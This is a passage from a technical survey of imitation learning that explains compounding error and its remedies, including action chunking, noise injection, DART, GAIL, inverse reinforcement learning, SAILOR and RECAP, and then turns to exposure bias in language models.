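| Robomimic square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
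| Robomimic tool hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to less compounding error. If a rollout starts from the same states as the demonstrations, an earlier observation has had less time to drift from them. Under their smoothness assumptions, chunks of length k, or a delay of k, reduce the worst-case error from order 2^T ε to at most order (k + 1)^(T/k) ε, if the policy predicts every action in the chunk to within ε on the expert's states. For T = 100 and k = 50, the multiplier on ε falls from about 10^30 to 2,601. But predicting 50 actions accurately from one observation is much harder than predicting one.

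They also found little relation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunks improved success on it. This counts against memory as the only explanation. However, their measure was the average prediction error over whole demonstrations, which could miss a short pause that decides whether the task succeeds.

Fixed delays did not match chunks on tool hang, but random delays came close. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy acts as an implicit ensemble, a group of predictors that each use an observation of a different age. Averaging those predictions gave 42.2 per cent success on tool hang, while choosing among them at random gave 71.8 per cent, so the benefit may come partly from the randomness. Combining several separately trained networks raised success to 87.6 per cent on tool hang and 41.5 per cent on transport.

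Results on a real robot arm were similar. In three tasks with 50 demonstrations each, random delays did at least as well as chunks, while a fixed delay generally did worse. All these experiments used 15 to 20 actions a second. At 50 to 60 a second, delayed policies did worse than chunks, perhaps because people revise their movements much less often than that and successive recorded actions are closely linked.

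Lazzati and colleagues doubt that longer contexts can fully replace chunks, and report that policies given a full history usually perform very poorly. Zeng and colleagues trained long-context policies that did well, but they used at least 200 demonstrations for most of them and found that more data helped long contexts most.

### An experiment that could settle it

The most useful next experiment would repeat Zhang and colleagues' tool-hang test with an expert that has no memory and rarely fails, using datasets of 50 to 1,000 demonstrations with no added noise. If k = 1 became the best execution length as the datasets grew, the benefit Zhang and colleagues found would be largely due to small datasets. If executing chunks still worked better with 1,000 demonstrations, the expert's memory could not be the reason.

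The researchers could then add pauses and hidden plans to the same expert and train policies with short and long contexts at each data size. Zeng and colleagues' account predicts that the pauses would make chunks useful again and that a longer context would remove the need for chunks. If chunks helped even with a long context and plenty of data, delayed policies trained on the same demonstrations would show whether the benefit came from using older observations or from executing a whole sequence.

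## Demonstrations that include disturbances and recoveries

Action chunking relies on a system that settles without feedback. For systems that may not settle, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method of learning from an expert's undisturbed behaviour can rule out exponential growth in error. The demonstrations therefore also have to show what the expert does when slightly off course.

### Coverage

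Demonstrations have good coverage if they include the expert's actions in the nearby states that the learner's errors will lead to. For example, in the one-dimensional system x′ = 1.2x + u, the expert chooses u = −0.5x. If x is always zero in the demonstrations, so is the expert's action, and every rule of the form u = kx fits the data perfectly. If a disturbance pushes x to 0.1, the expert chooses −0.05, which shows that k = −0.5.

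The same remedy works for Systems A and B, whose demonstrations look identical because p stays at zero. At p = 0.1 and q = 0, System A's expert chooses u_p = −0.125 and System B's expert chooses 0.094, so one disturbed step distinguishes them.

An expert whose behaviour varies enough can provide coverage without being disturbed. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a system that is stable under the expert's control, with smooth policies and expert states that are well spread at every step after the first. This means that within some region the probability density of the states varies gradually, and that the expert has only a small probability ν of being outside the region or close to its edge. If the summed action error on the expert's states, e, is already small, ordinary cloning satisfies

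J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ KT(e + √ν)

where K does not depend on T but grows with the square of the number of state dimensions. The exponential factor has gone, but the condition is demanding. A ν of one per cent adds 0.1 to the bracket, and the states must be spread out in every direction, which a careful driver's are not.

### Disturbing the action and recording the intention

Noise injection creates the missing variation on purpose. Zhang and colleagues, in the same paper as their analysis of chunking, use a simple version:

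```
D ← empty dataset
for each of n demonstrations, some clean and the rest disturbed:
    at every step:
        the expert observes the state x and chooses an action u
        if clean:      the system carries out u
        if disturbed:  the system carries out u + σz,
                       with z drawn at random from the unit ball
        add (x, u) to D
fit a policy to D by ordinary behavioural cloning
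```

The disturbance pushes the system slightly off course, and the expert responds to the new state at the next step. The recording therefore contains both the deviation and the correction.

The program records the action the expert intended. The disturbance is random, so the learner can't predict it from the state, and recording the disturbed action would only make the labels less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested this in HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, with noise that shifted each of six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Clones trained on the disturbed actions failed badly, while the same amount of noise improved clones trained on the intended actions.

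Some demonstrations must be recorded without disturbances, because disturbed runs may miss the states the policy will visit most. Suppose the state has 20 dimensions, each step gives x′ = x + u, and the expert chooses u = −x. Without disturbances, the expert reaches the origin in one step and stays there. If a random disturbance σz is added at every step of every run, each later state is σz. Only about one millionth of the volume of a 20-dimensional ball lies within half its radius of the centre, so the data contain almost no states near the origin. A policy can match the expert in all the recorded states and still choose a wrong action at the origin, where it will spend nearly all of its rollout.

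Smoothness limits this wrong action to a size proportional to σ². A single clean demonstration removes it, but more disturbed data of the same kind do not. In HalfCheetah, the exact proportion of clean runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones.

Noise can also be combined with chunking. On the tool-hang task with 50 demonstrations, adding noise to half of them helped policies that used short chunks. Noise is harmful with long chunks, because each chunk then includes the expert's responses to disturbances that hadn't happened when the chunk began.

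### A guarantee for systems that need feedback

Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers systems that may be unstable without feedback. It requires the system to have incremental stability with the expert in control, so the expert must be able to recover from small disturbances. The dynamics, the expert's policy and the learned policy must all be smooth, and σ must be below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. If half the demonstrations are clean,

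E_traj ≤ K(T/σ²) E_demo

Here E_demo is the squared action error summed over a demonstration from the mixed data. E_traj is the summed squared difference between the learner's rollout and the expert's, with each step's contribution capped at 1. K does not depend on T, so the multiplier on the training error grows in proportion to T instead of exponentially.

The clean demonstrations also allow larger disturbances. When all runs are disturbed, the bound has an extra term proportional to σ², so σ has to be small. For example, if E_demo is 0.0001 and we leave out T and the constants, this bound is 0.0001/σ² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0.1, where it equals 0.02. With the mixed data and σ = 0.5, the bound is 0.0004.

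If large errors are also suitably rare, the bound becomes the error on clean demonstrations plus a term of order (T/σ⁴)E_demo². For T = 600 and the same values of σ and E_demo, the second term is about 0.0001. Task length therefore matters much less once the policy is fairly accurate.

The theorem works because the learner's errors and the injected noise both enter the system through the actions. The learner's action is the expert's action plus an error, so as long as the errors are small, its rollout resembles a run of the expert with small disturbances. To a first approximation, a deviation δ from the expert's path develops as

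δ_{t+1} = M_t δ_t + B_t w_t

where w_t is the disturbance to the action, B_t describes its immediate effect on the state, and M_t describes how the system under the expert's control passes on earlier deviations. With random disturbances of size σ, the covariance of δ_t is about σ²W_t, where W_t adds up the effects of all earlier disturbances. Engineers call W_t the controllability Gramian. In the one-number example, M is 0.7 and B is 1, so W settles at 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, or about 1.96.

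Where W_t is large, the learner's errors cause large deviations, but the disturbed demonstrations also contain many examples of how to correct them. Where W_t is small, there are few examples, but errors rarely take the learner there. The data therefore do not need to be spread out in every direction, unlike the data required for Simchowitz and colleagues' result.

### Comparisons with DAgger and DART

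Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) had earlier proposed *DART*, which fits the noise to the learner's mistakes. DART first trains a policy on some demonstrations and compares the policy's actions with the supervisor's on held-out demonstrations. It then injects noise with the same covariance as the differences, so the disturbances are largest where the policy errs most. The designer scales up the noise to allow for larger errors in rollouts, collects more demonstrations and retrains on all the data.

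DART did as well as DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks. On Humanoid, the hardest, it took a third of DAgger's computing time. The disturbances reduced the supervisor's reward by only 5 per cent, whereas the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80 per cent less than the supervisor.

Laskey and colleagues also asked four people to teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per policy, plain cloning succeeded in 49 per cent of tests. Replacing 30 of the demonstrations with ones disturbed by noise raised this to 79 per cent. Doubling the noise scale lowered it to 72 per cent, perhaps because people found the stronger disturbances hard to handle.

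Zhang and colleagues compared their simpler method with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using 300-step demonstrations from trained programs. They collected all their data in advance, while DAgger and DART split the same number of demonstrations into five rounds. In HalfCheetah, the simpler method matched the other two when its disturbances were large enough. In Humanoid, its simple noise gave reliable results, while DAgger suffered from poor early rollouts and DART from noise that was too strongly shaped.

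Laskey and colleagues had found that noise of equal size in all directions worked badly. The amount of noise may explain the difference. In their experiment, this noise had a typical length of about 4.1 across Humanoid's 17 motor commands, while Zhang and colleagues used at most 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated interaction with the expert. Their theorem supports this by showing that one round of suitable data can prevent error from growing exponentially, provided the learner can reach a low error on the mixed data. It does not rule out a benefit from further rounds, which they leave to future work. The good results on the two simulated tasks are encouraging but do not directly test the theorem, because motion changes abruptly when feet strike the ground and the tasks may not meet the smoothness condition.

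### Side cameras and altered trajectories

Designers of self-driving cars collected similar data without disturbing the car. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built on ALVINN's use of shifted images by mounting three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded what the central one would have seen if the car had been off-centre. Software produced other shifts and rotations from the nearest camera's image, and changed each steering label to one that would return the car to the right position and direction within two seconds.

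The software treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. This distorted cars, poles and trees, though Bojarski and colleagues report that the distortions caused no serious problem in training. They had collected about 72 hours of driving data by March 2016. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered for about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns between roads. They did not report results for a version trained without the extra images, so it is unclear how much those images helped.

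Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale made that comparison in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). Their network received a map-like view from above, which they could redraw for any position of the car. They took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path through the new position to the original end. In training, they gave these examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

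They then started the car off-centre on the approach to a bend, in 20 variations. The clone trained without altered trajectories never recovered. With them, it recovered in the half of the cases with lower starting speeds. The network recovered in all 20 when training also penalised collisions and leaving the road, and put less emphasis on imitation. For every version, training hid the car's past motion in half the examples, which made the network less likely to be copying earlier movements.

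In another test, the car had to pass a parked vehicle. The clone collided about half the time. Adding only altered trajectories taught the car to return to its lane, but it still hit the parked vehicle about as often. The best version, which was trained without the imitation loss on a random half of the examples, collided in 10 per cent of cases.

### Synthetic corrections for robots

In more recent work, robots or simulators generate the extra data. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) describes a robot that performs new movements around a demonstrated path and adds them to the training set. Across several real and simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 36 to 82 per cent. In *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (2025), the demonstrator marks how much precision the movement needs, because a robot that explores freely can hit things where clearance is tight.

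A designer can also aim the corrections at the learner's likely errors. *RESample* (2025) runs the current policy to find common deviations, then selects recoverable trajectories that the training data cover poorly. Changing the colours or textures in an image adds no corrective actions. Hu and colleagues describe a method by Ke and colleagues that uses demonstrations to learn a model of how actions change the state, then uses the model to calculate corrective labels near the demonstrated path.

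*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in the BEHAVIOR robotics challenge, used coding agents to write recovery scripts. A script might have the robot approach an object, grasp it, rotate it, release it and return control to the policy. Training on such recoveries raised success at turning on a radio from about 50 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent. For hanging pictures, it fixed the targeted failure but not the whole task. As the main training run continued, the ordinary policy closed most of the gap without the recoveries, so they were probably most useful to undertrained policies.

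In exploratory tests, the AI model Astra solved every short recovery task the team tried, so its solutions could be a cheaper source of demonstrations. The team did not have time to train the policy on them.

### Recoveries staged in advance

A person can also put the robot into a failed position and demonstrate how to recover. In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for four tabletop tasks, including stacking cubes and inserting a brush into a cup. They also recorded people recovering from similar failures with their own hands, which produced about 517 recoveries an hour, compared with 49 when people controlled the robot remotely.

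The network learns from the human recordings when a correction is needed and how much of it remains. The method does not copy the hand's motion, because a hand moves differently from a gripper. Instead, the network learns from robot recordings which way to move and how to handle contact. A separate output, the gate, turns the correction signal on only in states that need it.

The table gives average success rates in per cent. Every row includes 50 ordinary robot demonstrations.

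| Additional training data | Ordinary start | Failed start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 0 |
| 300 ordinary human demonstrations | 45.0 | 0 |
| 300 human recoveries | 42.5 | 8.8 |
| 50 robot recoveries | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| 50 robot and 300 human recoveries, simply mixed | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| The same recoveries, with the gated method | 80.0 | 85.0 |

The ordinary human demonstrations did not improve recovery, so the gain from 50 robot recoveries is unlikely to be due only to more data. The improvement in success from ordinary starts is harder to interpret, because Ge and colleagues did not test 50 more ordinary robot demonstrations. They could have collected 30 more robot recoveries with roughly the effort needed for the 300 human ones, but a policy trained with 80 robot recoveries succeeded from only 60 per cent of failed starts. Leaving the correction signal on all the time reduced the success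 rate for ordinary starts from 80 to 70 per cent.

### Where disturbances and corrections fall short

Disturbing a real machine can be dangerous, because a push large enough to produce a useful recovery could send a car into the next lane or a robot arm into a person. Even in simulation, Zhang and colleagues limited the noise on the Humanoid task because too much made the expert fall over. They also warn that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots.

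Synthetic data avoid some of this danger, but a policy trained on wrong labels can learn the error they were meant to prevent. In the one-number example, the correct action at x = 0.1 is −0.05. A policy trained with a synthetic label of −0.01 would learn the rule u = −0.1x, under which x grows by 10 per cent a step. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that synthetic data save money only if the actions and their recorded outcomes remain valid. One safeguard it describes is to carry out the generated movements and record the actual outcomes.

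Small disturbances also don't show the learner how to recover from large mistakes. Suppose the noise in the one-number example is anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 at each step. Successive disturbances partly cancel, so x typically stays within about 0.08 of zero, and it can never get further than 0.33. A learner that errs by 0.1 in the same direction at every step would approach that limit, and a single larger mistake could take x well beyond it. Disturbances that last several steps push the system further off course, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) illustrates steering noise that makes a car drift to the right before it recovers.

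Staged recoveries can show a robot how to pick up a cup it has dropped, which steering noise cannot do, but they cover only the kinds of failure that the designer thought to include. Ge and colleagues varied the failed positions in their tests but took them from the same families as the training examples, and they do not claim that the policy can recover from new kinds of failure.

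## Learning from practice without an expert on call

A learner that practises on the real task or in a simulator makes its own mistakes, so the designer does not have to foresee them. No expert labels the states it reaches, but it can compare its rollouts with the demonstrations and adjust its policy until the two are hard to tell apart.

### Training against a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, GAIL. It combines a classifier, which learns to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error:

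```
π ← initial policy;  D ← initial classifier
repeat:
    run π and record its states and actions
    adjust D to raise  E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))]
    adjust π to lower its total cost over a rollout,
        where each step costs log D(s, a)
```

D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. E_π averages over the learner's rollouts, and E_E averages over the demonstrations. The first adjustment makes the classifier more accurate, and the second makes the learner harder to detect. Ho and Ermon limit the size of each policy change because cost estimates from a few rollouts are noisy.

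The best possible classifier gives D = ρ_π/(ρ_π + ρ_E), where ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the pair occurs under the learner and the expert. Suppose the cloned car spends 2 per cent of its time more than half a metre from the lane centre, and the expert 0.01 per cent. If the classifier uses only this distinction, D is 0.995 beyond half a metre and 0.495 within it. The corresponding costs, log D, are −0.005 and −0.70, so each time step spent beyond half a metre costs about 0.70 more. Reinforcement learning adds up the costs of all later steps, so a small steering error that starts a long drift has a high total cost, even if the classifier can't detect the error itself.

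Cloning has no such signal, because its loss covers only the expert's states. In the one-number example, it could not distinguish the rule u = −0.1x, which fails, from u = −0.9x, which works. A classifier could easily distinguish them, because in a rollout the first rule takes x far outside the range seen in the demonstrations.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, cloning and GAIL would both reproduce the expert's rollouts, but they weigh an imperfect learner's errors differently.

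GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to minimise that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that, with no restriction on the cost function, these two steps produce a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions in them as often as the expert does. GAIL trains the policy to match these frequencies directly. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not class GAIL fully as inverse reinforcement learning because it doesn't recover the expert's reward function.

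Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on nine simulated control tasks, using small sets of demonstrations in which each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. On Humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size. Cloning did well on four other walking and running tasks once it had enough data, and it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, an arm-positioning task. GAIL's advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce and the task was hard. GAIL needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from the true costs.

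### Which mismatch each method controls

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, explain the difference by asking what each method compares. Let F be a set of possible cost functions f that includes the true one. The largest average difference per step between the learner's costs and the expert's is

m = (1/T) max_{f∈F} ( E_π[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)] − E_E[Σ_t f(s_t, a_t)] )

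The true cost is one of the candidates, so the learner's extra cost is at most Tm, even if the learner doesn't know which candidate it is. GAIL minimises a related mismatch, with the classifier in place of f.

Other methods compare the future costs of the learner's and the expert's actions, either in the expert's states or in the learner's. In the table, m is the average per-step mismatch of the kind each row describes, scaled so that the largest possible mismatch is about 1. The limits leave out constants.

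| What the learner matches | What training requires | Examples | Limit on extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs over its own rollouts | Practice | GAIL | Tm |
| Future costs of actions in the expert's states | Recordings only | Cloning | T²m |
| Future costs of actions in the learner's states | Practice and an expert on call | DAgger, AggreVaTe | uTm |

The first limit needs no expert and looks better than DAgger's, but the same value of m can be much harder to reach. Suppose a policy drives off the cliff road at the first decision in 1 per cent of 600-step drives and otherwise matches the expert. On the expert's states, its average error ε is one in 60,000, so T²ε gives an extra cost of 6. In the policy's own rollouts, the car is off the road in 1 per cent of all steps, so m is about 0.01 and Tm is also 6.

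Matching rollouts has made the fault about 600 times more visible in training, but it has not made the cliff less dangerous. Swamy and colleagues show that when mistakes are unrecoverable, keeping m constant as the task gets longer can require the action error to shrink in proportion to 1/T. They conclude that neither practice nor expert labels reliably prevent quadratic growth in such problems.

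Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, reach a similar result for tasks without a fixed end, where a cost k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Their limit grows with the square of this horizon for cloning and linearly for GAIL. The cloning limit again uses the error in actions in the expert's states, while the GAIL limit uses the error in the whole distribution of states and actions. Xu and colleagues point out that the comparison does not make GAIL better overall, and that GAIL's guarantee requires successful optimisation.

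The classifier also has to be flexible enough to detect differences that matter to the true cost. But a very flexible classifier can pick out chance features of a small set of demonstrations, and the learner then has to imitate those too.

### What known dynamics are worth

In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues noted that Xu and colleagues' analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes known dynamics, since it leaves out the practice needed to discover where actions lead. They also noted that GAIL's guaranteed error in that analysis falls only as 1/√N with N demonstrations, compared with 1/N for cloning. Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many demonstrations with GAIL and ten times as many with cloning.

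MIMIC-MD, the method that Rajaraman and colleagues had proposed in 2020, combines the two approaches. It copies the expert's action in every state that the demonstrations contain. In the remaining states, it uses the known dynamics to choose actions that bring its distribution of states and actions as close as possible to an estimate of the expert's. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, its shortfall is at most about

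min{ T√(|S|/N), |S|T^(3/2)/N }

Ignoring constants, a 600-step task with 50 states and an allowed shortfall of 6 needs about 3 million demonstrations under cloning's limit of |S|T²/N, and about 122,000 under MIMIC-MD's. The 2021 paper proved that the 3/2 power of T in MIMIC-MD's limit is the best achievable in general, and showed that a computer can find MIMIC-MD's policy in a reasonable time.

If the expert is known to be optimal, the learner can do even better by ruling out any reward under which the expert's behaviour would be suboptimal. For problems with three states and a reward only at the end, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method whose shortfall shrinks as 1/N and does not grow with T. Assuming an optimal expert does not improve the worst case when the dynamics are unknown.

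### The cost of searching

A learner that has to discover the dynamics by practice may have to search a very large number of paths. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a binary tree in which the expert always turns left. During training, the learned reward function can put a spurious reward on any of the final branches, and the learner then has to find it. A tree with 30 turns has about a billion final branches.

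Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the amount of practice needed can grow exponentially with T. Their method avoids this by starting rollouts from states in the demonstrations. The learner begins at a random point on the expert's path, tries an action and then follows its current policy to the end. In the tree, it only has to compare two branches at each of the 30 turns on that path.

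Restarting the learner from the expert's states brings back the T² limit, because the learner again trains on states it may not reach by itself. The method still has an advantage over cloning because each rollout includes the mistakes the learner makes after the restart.

In an example from Swamy and colleagues, the aim is to stay out of the bottom of three rows, and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose T = 100 and the learner's policy for the second step wrongly moves down with probability 0.1, after which the learner never moves back up. Cloning trains the learner to go straight at the first step, as the expert did, and it loses 9.9 on average. A learner that tries both options finds that it loses nothing if it departs from the expert's action and moves up first, because the later mistake then only takes it down to the middle row.

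The practical method, FILTER, mixes restarts with ordinary rollouts to limit both the search and the drift. It found strong policies faster than training without restarts on four of five simulated tasks. Restarting in half of the rollouts worked best for walking and running, while restarting in every rollout worked best in mazes. In theory, the smaller of the T² and linear limits applies to FILTER. Each limit depends on its own training error, and the theory does not guarantee that training on the mixture makes either error small.

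These experiments also show that the benefit of practice depends on the task. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the walking and running tasks. So Swamy and colleagues made these tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's chosen action with a random one, which had never happened in the expert's recordings.

Restarting is easy in many simulators but often impossible on a real machine. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead adds the expert's recorded steps to the experience from which the learner estimates future rewards. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learner with this addition reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance on four simulated tasks after roughly 0.7 to 1.5 million steps of practice, which would take 19 to 42 continuous hours at ten steps a second.

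### Unstable training and inaccurate simulators

GAIL can be unstable because the classifier and the policy keep changing each other's task. If the policy fits the current classifier too closely, the next classifier may penalise the behaviour that the current one rewards. Swamy and colleagues therefore made several changes to the original method for their 2023 baseline, including a penalty on sharp changes in the classifier's output, a different measure of mismatch and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning.

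GAIL's reward, −log D, causes another problem because it is always positive. In a task that ends on success, the policy can collect more reward by delaying success. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) aims to remove bias from the reward and reduce the amount of practice needed.

A simulator makes practice safe and inexpensive, but its errors can reintroduce the drift that practice was meant to remove. If the simulated tyres grip better than the real ones, a policy that keeps to the expert's path in simulation may slide wide on the road. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (2022) notes that methods matching the expert's states and actions are not robust to such differences. Traffic is another source of error, because vehicles replayed from a recording do not react when the learner brakes or changes lane.

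### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

Restarts can waste practice if the learner physically cannot follow the expert. A robot that cannot jump as high as a person gains little from practising a dunk from beside the hoop, because it will never get there. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* recommends adding restarts from states that a good policy within the learner's abilities would visit. These states can come from mediocre demonstrations by a similar robot. In simulated tests, learning improved when the restart states better covered the path of a good policy the robot could carry out. One of these tests used a barrier to block a four-legged robot from the expert's route through a maze.

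The accompanying algorithm, GUITAR, has an extra cost of at most

Tε_Π + T²ε_opt + T√(log|F|/n)

where n is the number of training rounds and |F| measures the size of the set of cost functions. The second term comes from imperfect policy optimisation, and more practice can reduce it. The first comes from the learner's limitations. For restarts from the expert's states, ε_Π is the largest gap between the improvement that the best actions could bring there and the improvement that the best available policy could bring.

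This first term is linear in T only if ε_Π stays constant. In the worst case, ε_Π can grow to T, so the theorem is useful for tasks that the learner can do nearly as well in another way. A layup would count if it earned nearly as much as the dunk. Without a condition like this, the same paper shows that the number of queries or practice steps needed can grow exponentially with T, even if an expert can score any action.

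### Searching for corrections at run time

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) describes SAILOR, a system that learns from practice how to plan a recovery. SAILOR starts with a diffusion policy cloned from demonstrations, runs it, and trains two models on the rollouts and the demonstrations. A world model predicts the effects of actions, and a reward model scores how closely the resulting states resemble the expert's.

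At run time, the cloned policy proposes the next eight actions. SAILOR adds many random corrections to the proposal, simulates the results in the world model, and then tries more corrections close to the ones that score best. The robot carries out the first action of the corrected plan, observes again and repeats the search. During training, SAILOR also periodically retrains the cloned policy on the corrected actions. This resembles DAgger with the planner in place of the human expert.

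On 12 camera-based manipulation tasks from three benchmarks, SAILOR outperformed diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations, at several dataset sizes. The diffusion policies still did worse when given five to ten times as many demonstrations. SAILOR received no task reward and no human corrections, so the gain is good evidence that a policy can learn recovery from practice. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because SAILOR also had extra rollouts and more computation per action.

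A planner can also exploit faults in its world model. *Physical AI* warns that this can inflate estimates of success, and recommends measuring results on the physical robot. SAILOR limits the risk by planning only a few steps ahead, using new observations after every action and updating its models on its own rollouts. It also lowers a plan's score when several networks disagree about the plan's long-term value. Jain and colleagues report that SAILOR was robust to such exploitation.

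Errors also compound in world models, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. Xu and colleagues show that training a world model to match whole distributions, as GAIL does for policies, gives an error bound that grows linearly with the effective horizon, while earlier bounds for models trained on one-step predictions grew quadratically.

### Reinforcement learning from success and failure

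Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, reward the robot for completing its task instead of for resembling the expert. Their starting point is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Their method, RECAP, then repeats three steps:

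1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator may also take over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the attempts to predict how much longer the robot will take to succeed. Its predictions are worse for states that tend to lead to failure.
3. The policy trains on all the data, with an extra input that marks each action as better or worse than expected. When the robot works, this input is set to "better".

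The mark depends on the action's advantage:

A_t = (reward over the next k steps) + V_{t+k} − V_t

V is the predicted total reward from a state, and each step before success reduces the total reward by a fixed amount. Suppose a robot folding a shirt is predicted to need another 40 seconds. If the prediction after five seconds of work is 30 more, the robot is five seconds ahead, and the advantage, measured in seconds, is +5. If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the prediction is now 60, the advantage is −25. The policy can therefore learn from its failures without treating them as examples to copy.

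On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled throughput (the number of successes in a given time) and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. It also assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory.

These results are strong evidence that practice can greatly improve a cloned policy, but several causes may have contributed. The training data included operators' corrections, a form of DAgger, so the policy still had some expert help. Fewer failures alone would not usually double throughput. If every attempt took the same time, halving the failure rate would double throughput only if two-thirds of attempts had failed before. Cutting failures from 20 to 10 per cent would raise it by only an eighth, so most of a doubling would have to come from spending less time on each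 attempt.

Less drift may account for some of the time saved, since a robot that drops fewer sleeves spends less time picking them up. But RECAP also favours fast actions when nothing has gone wrong, so it can outperform the people who supplied the demonstrations. GAIL and SAILOR give no incentive to go faster than the expert, because their rewards favour behaviour that looks like the expert's. Amin and colleagues aim to exceed the speed and reliability of human operators, but an improvement over the robot's earlier policy does not show that RECAP has achieved this.

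Swamy and colleagues' 2023 paper cites three driving studies from 2022 as examples of state-of-the-art results from inverse reinforcement learning. As with RECAP, the reason for an improvement can be unclear. A driving policy trained to avoid collisions may crash less because it now corrects its own drift, or because it leaves more room than the recorded drivers did.

To separate faster execution from better recovery, a designer could first check whether the robot finishes the task faster than the expert did, counting only rollouts without visible mistakes. The designer could then start the policies from before and after practice in the same off-course states and compare how often they recover. *Physical AI* recommends reporting completion time and recovery rate separately from overall success, along with the amount of practice and the number of human interventions.

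## Language models that continue their own text

A robot needs practice partly because its designer can't calculate exactly how each action will change the world. For a language model that only writes text, the effect of each action can be calculated exactly. The model outputs a token (a word or part of a word), the program adds it to the text so far, and the longer text becomes the next input.

In imitation learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. A rollout is a complete answer, and T is its length in tokens. The expert is whoever wrote the training text. In the first stage of training, that is a very large number of people. Later, it is often a person who writes sample answers or a stronger model (the teacher).

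### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

In training, a language model predicts each token from the recorded tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose a text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but the model gives most of its probability to "Sydney". The model is penalised once for the mistake, then predicts the next token with "Canberra" in the preceding text. In use, it would probably write "Sydney" and have to continue from that. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, which is the same as policy-induced distribution shift.

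Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) analysed exposure bias as an imitation learning problem in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, and found that it makes errors accumulate and lowers the quality of the text. They also examined why perplexity, a standard test score, does not capture this effect. Perplexity is the exponential of the average logarithmic loss per token on human text, so it measures the model only on the expert's states, as held-out error does for a cloned driver.

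Text is in some ways an easier case than driving. The designer knows the exact effect of every token and can restart the model from any point in any text. Tokens are discrete, so the model can match the expert exactly. Training also normally uses logarithmic loss, for which Foster and colleagues proved their guarantee without the factor of T².

A language model must generalise even when it continues human text, because nearly every state (the text so far) is new. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 20-token passage has far more possible versions than any training set could hold. The model also can't delete a token, although it can write a correction.

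Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. At each position in a training text, the program sometimes replaces the recorded previous token with one the model chose, and does so more often as training goes on. The model is still trained to predict the next token of the recorded text.

The recorded next word can be the wrong target when the model has chosen the previous word itself. Suppose half the training texts read "heads heads" and the other half "tails tails". If the training program always replaces the first word with the model's own choice, the recorded second word is equally likely to be "heads" or "tails" whichever word the model chose. The best prediction is then an even split, so the trained model writes "heads tails" or "tails heads" half the time, though neither appears in the training texts. DAgger avoids this by asking the expert what should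 follow the learner's own first word. In Ross and colleagues' handwriting task, the recorded labels were still correct after a mistake because the right letter did not depend on the previous prediction, whereas the right word in ordinary text often does.

### LeCun's argument

The best-known argument that errors must ruin long texts comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

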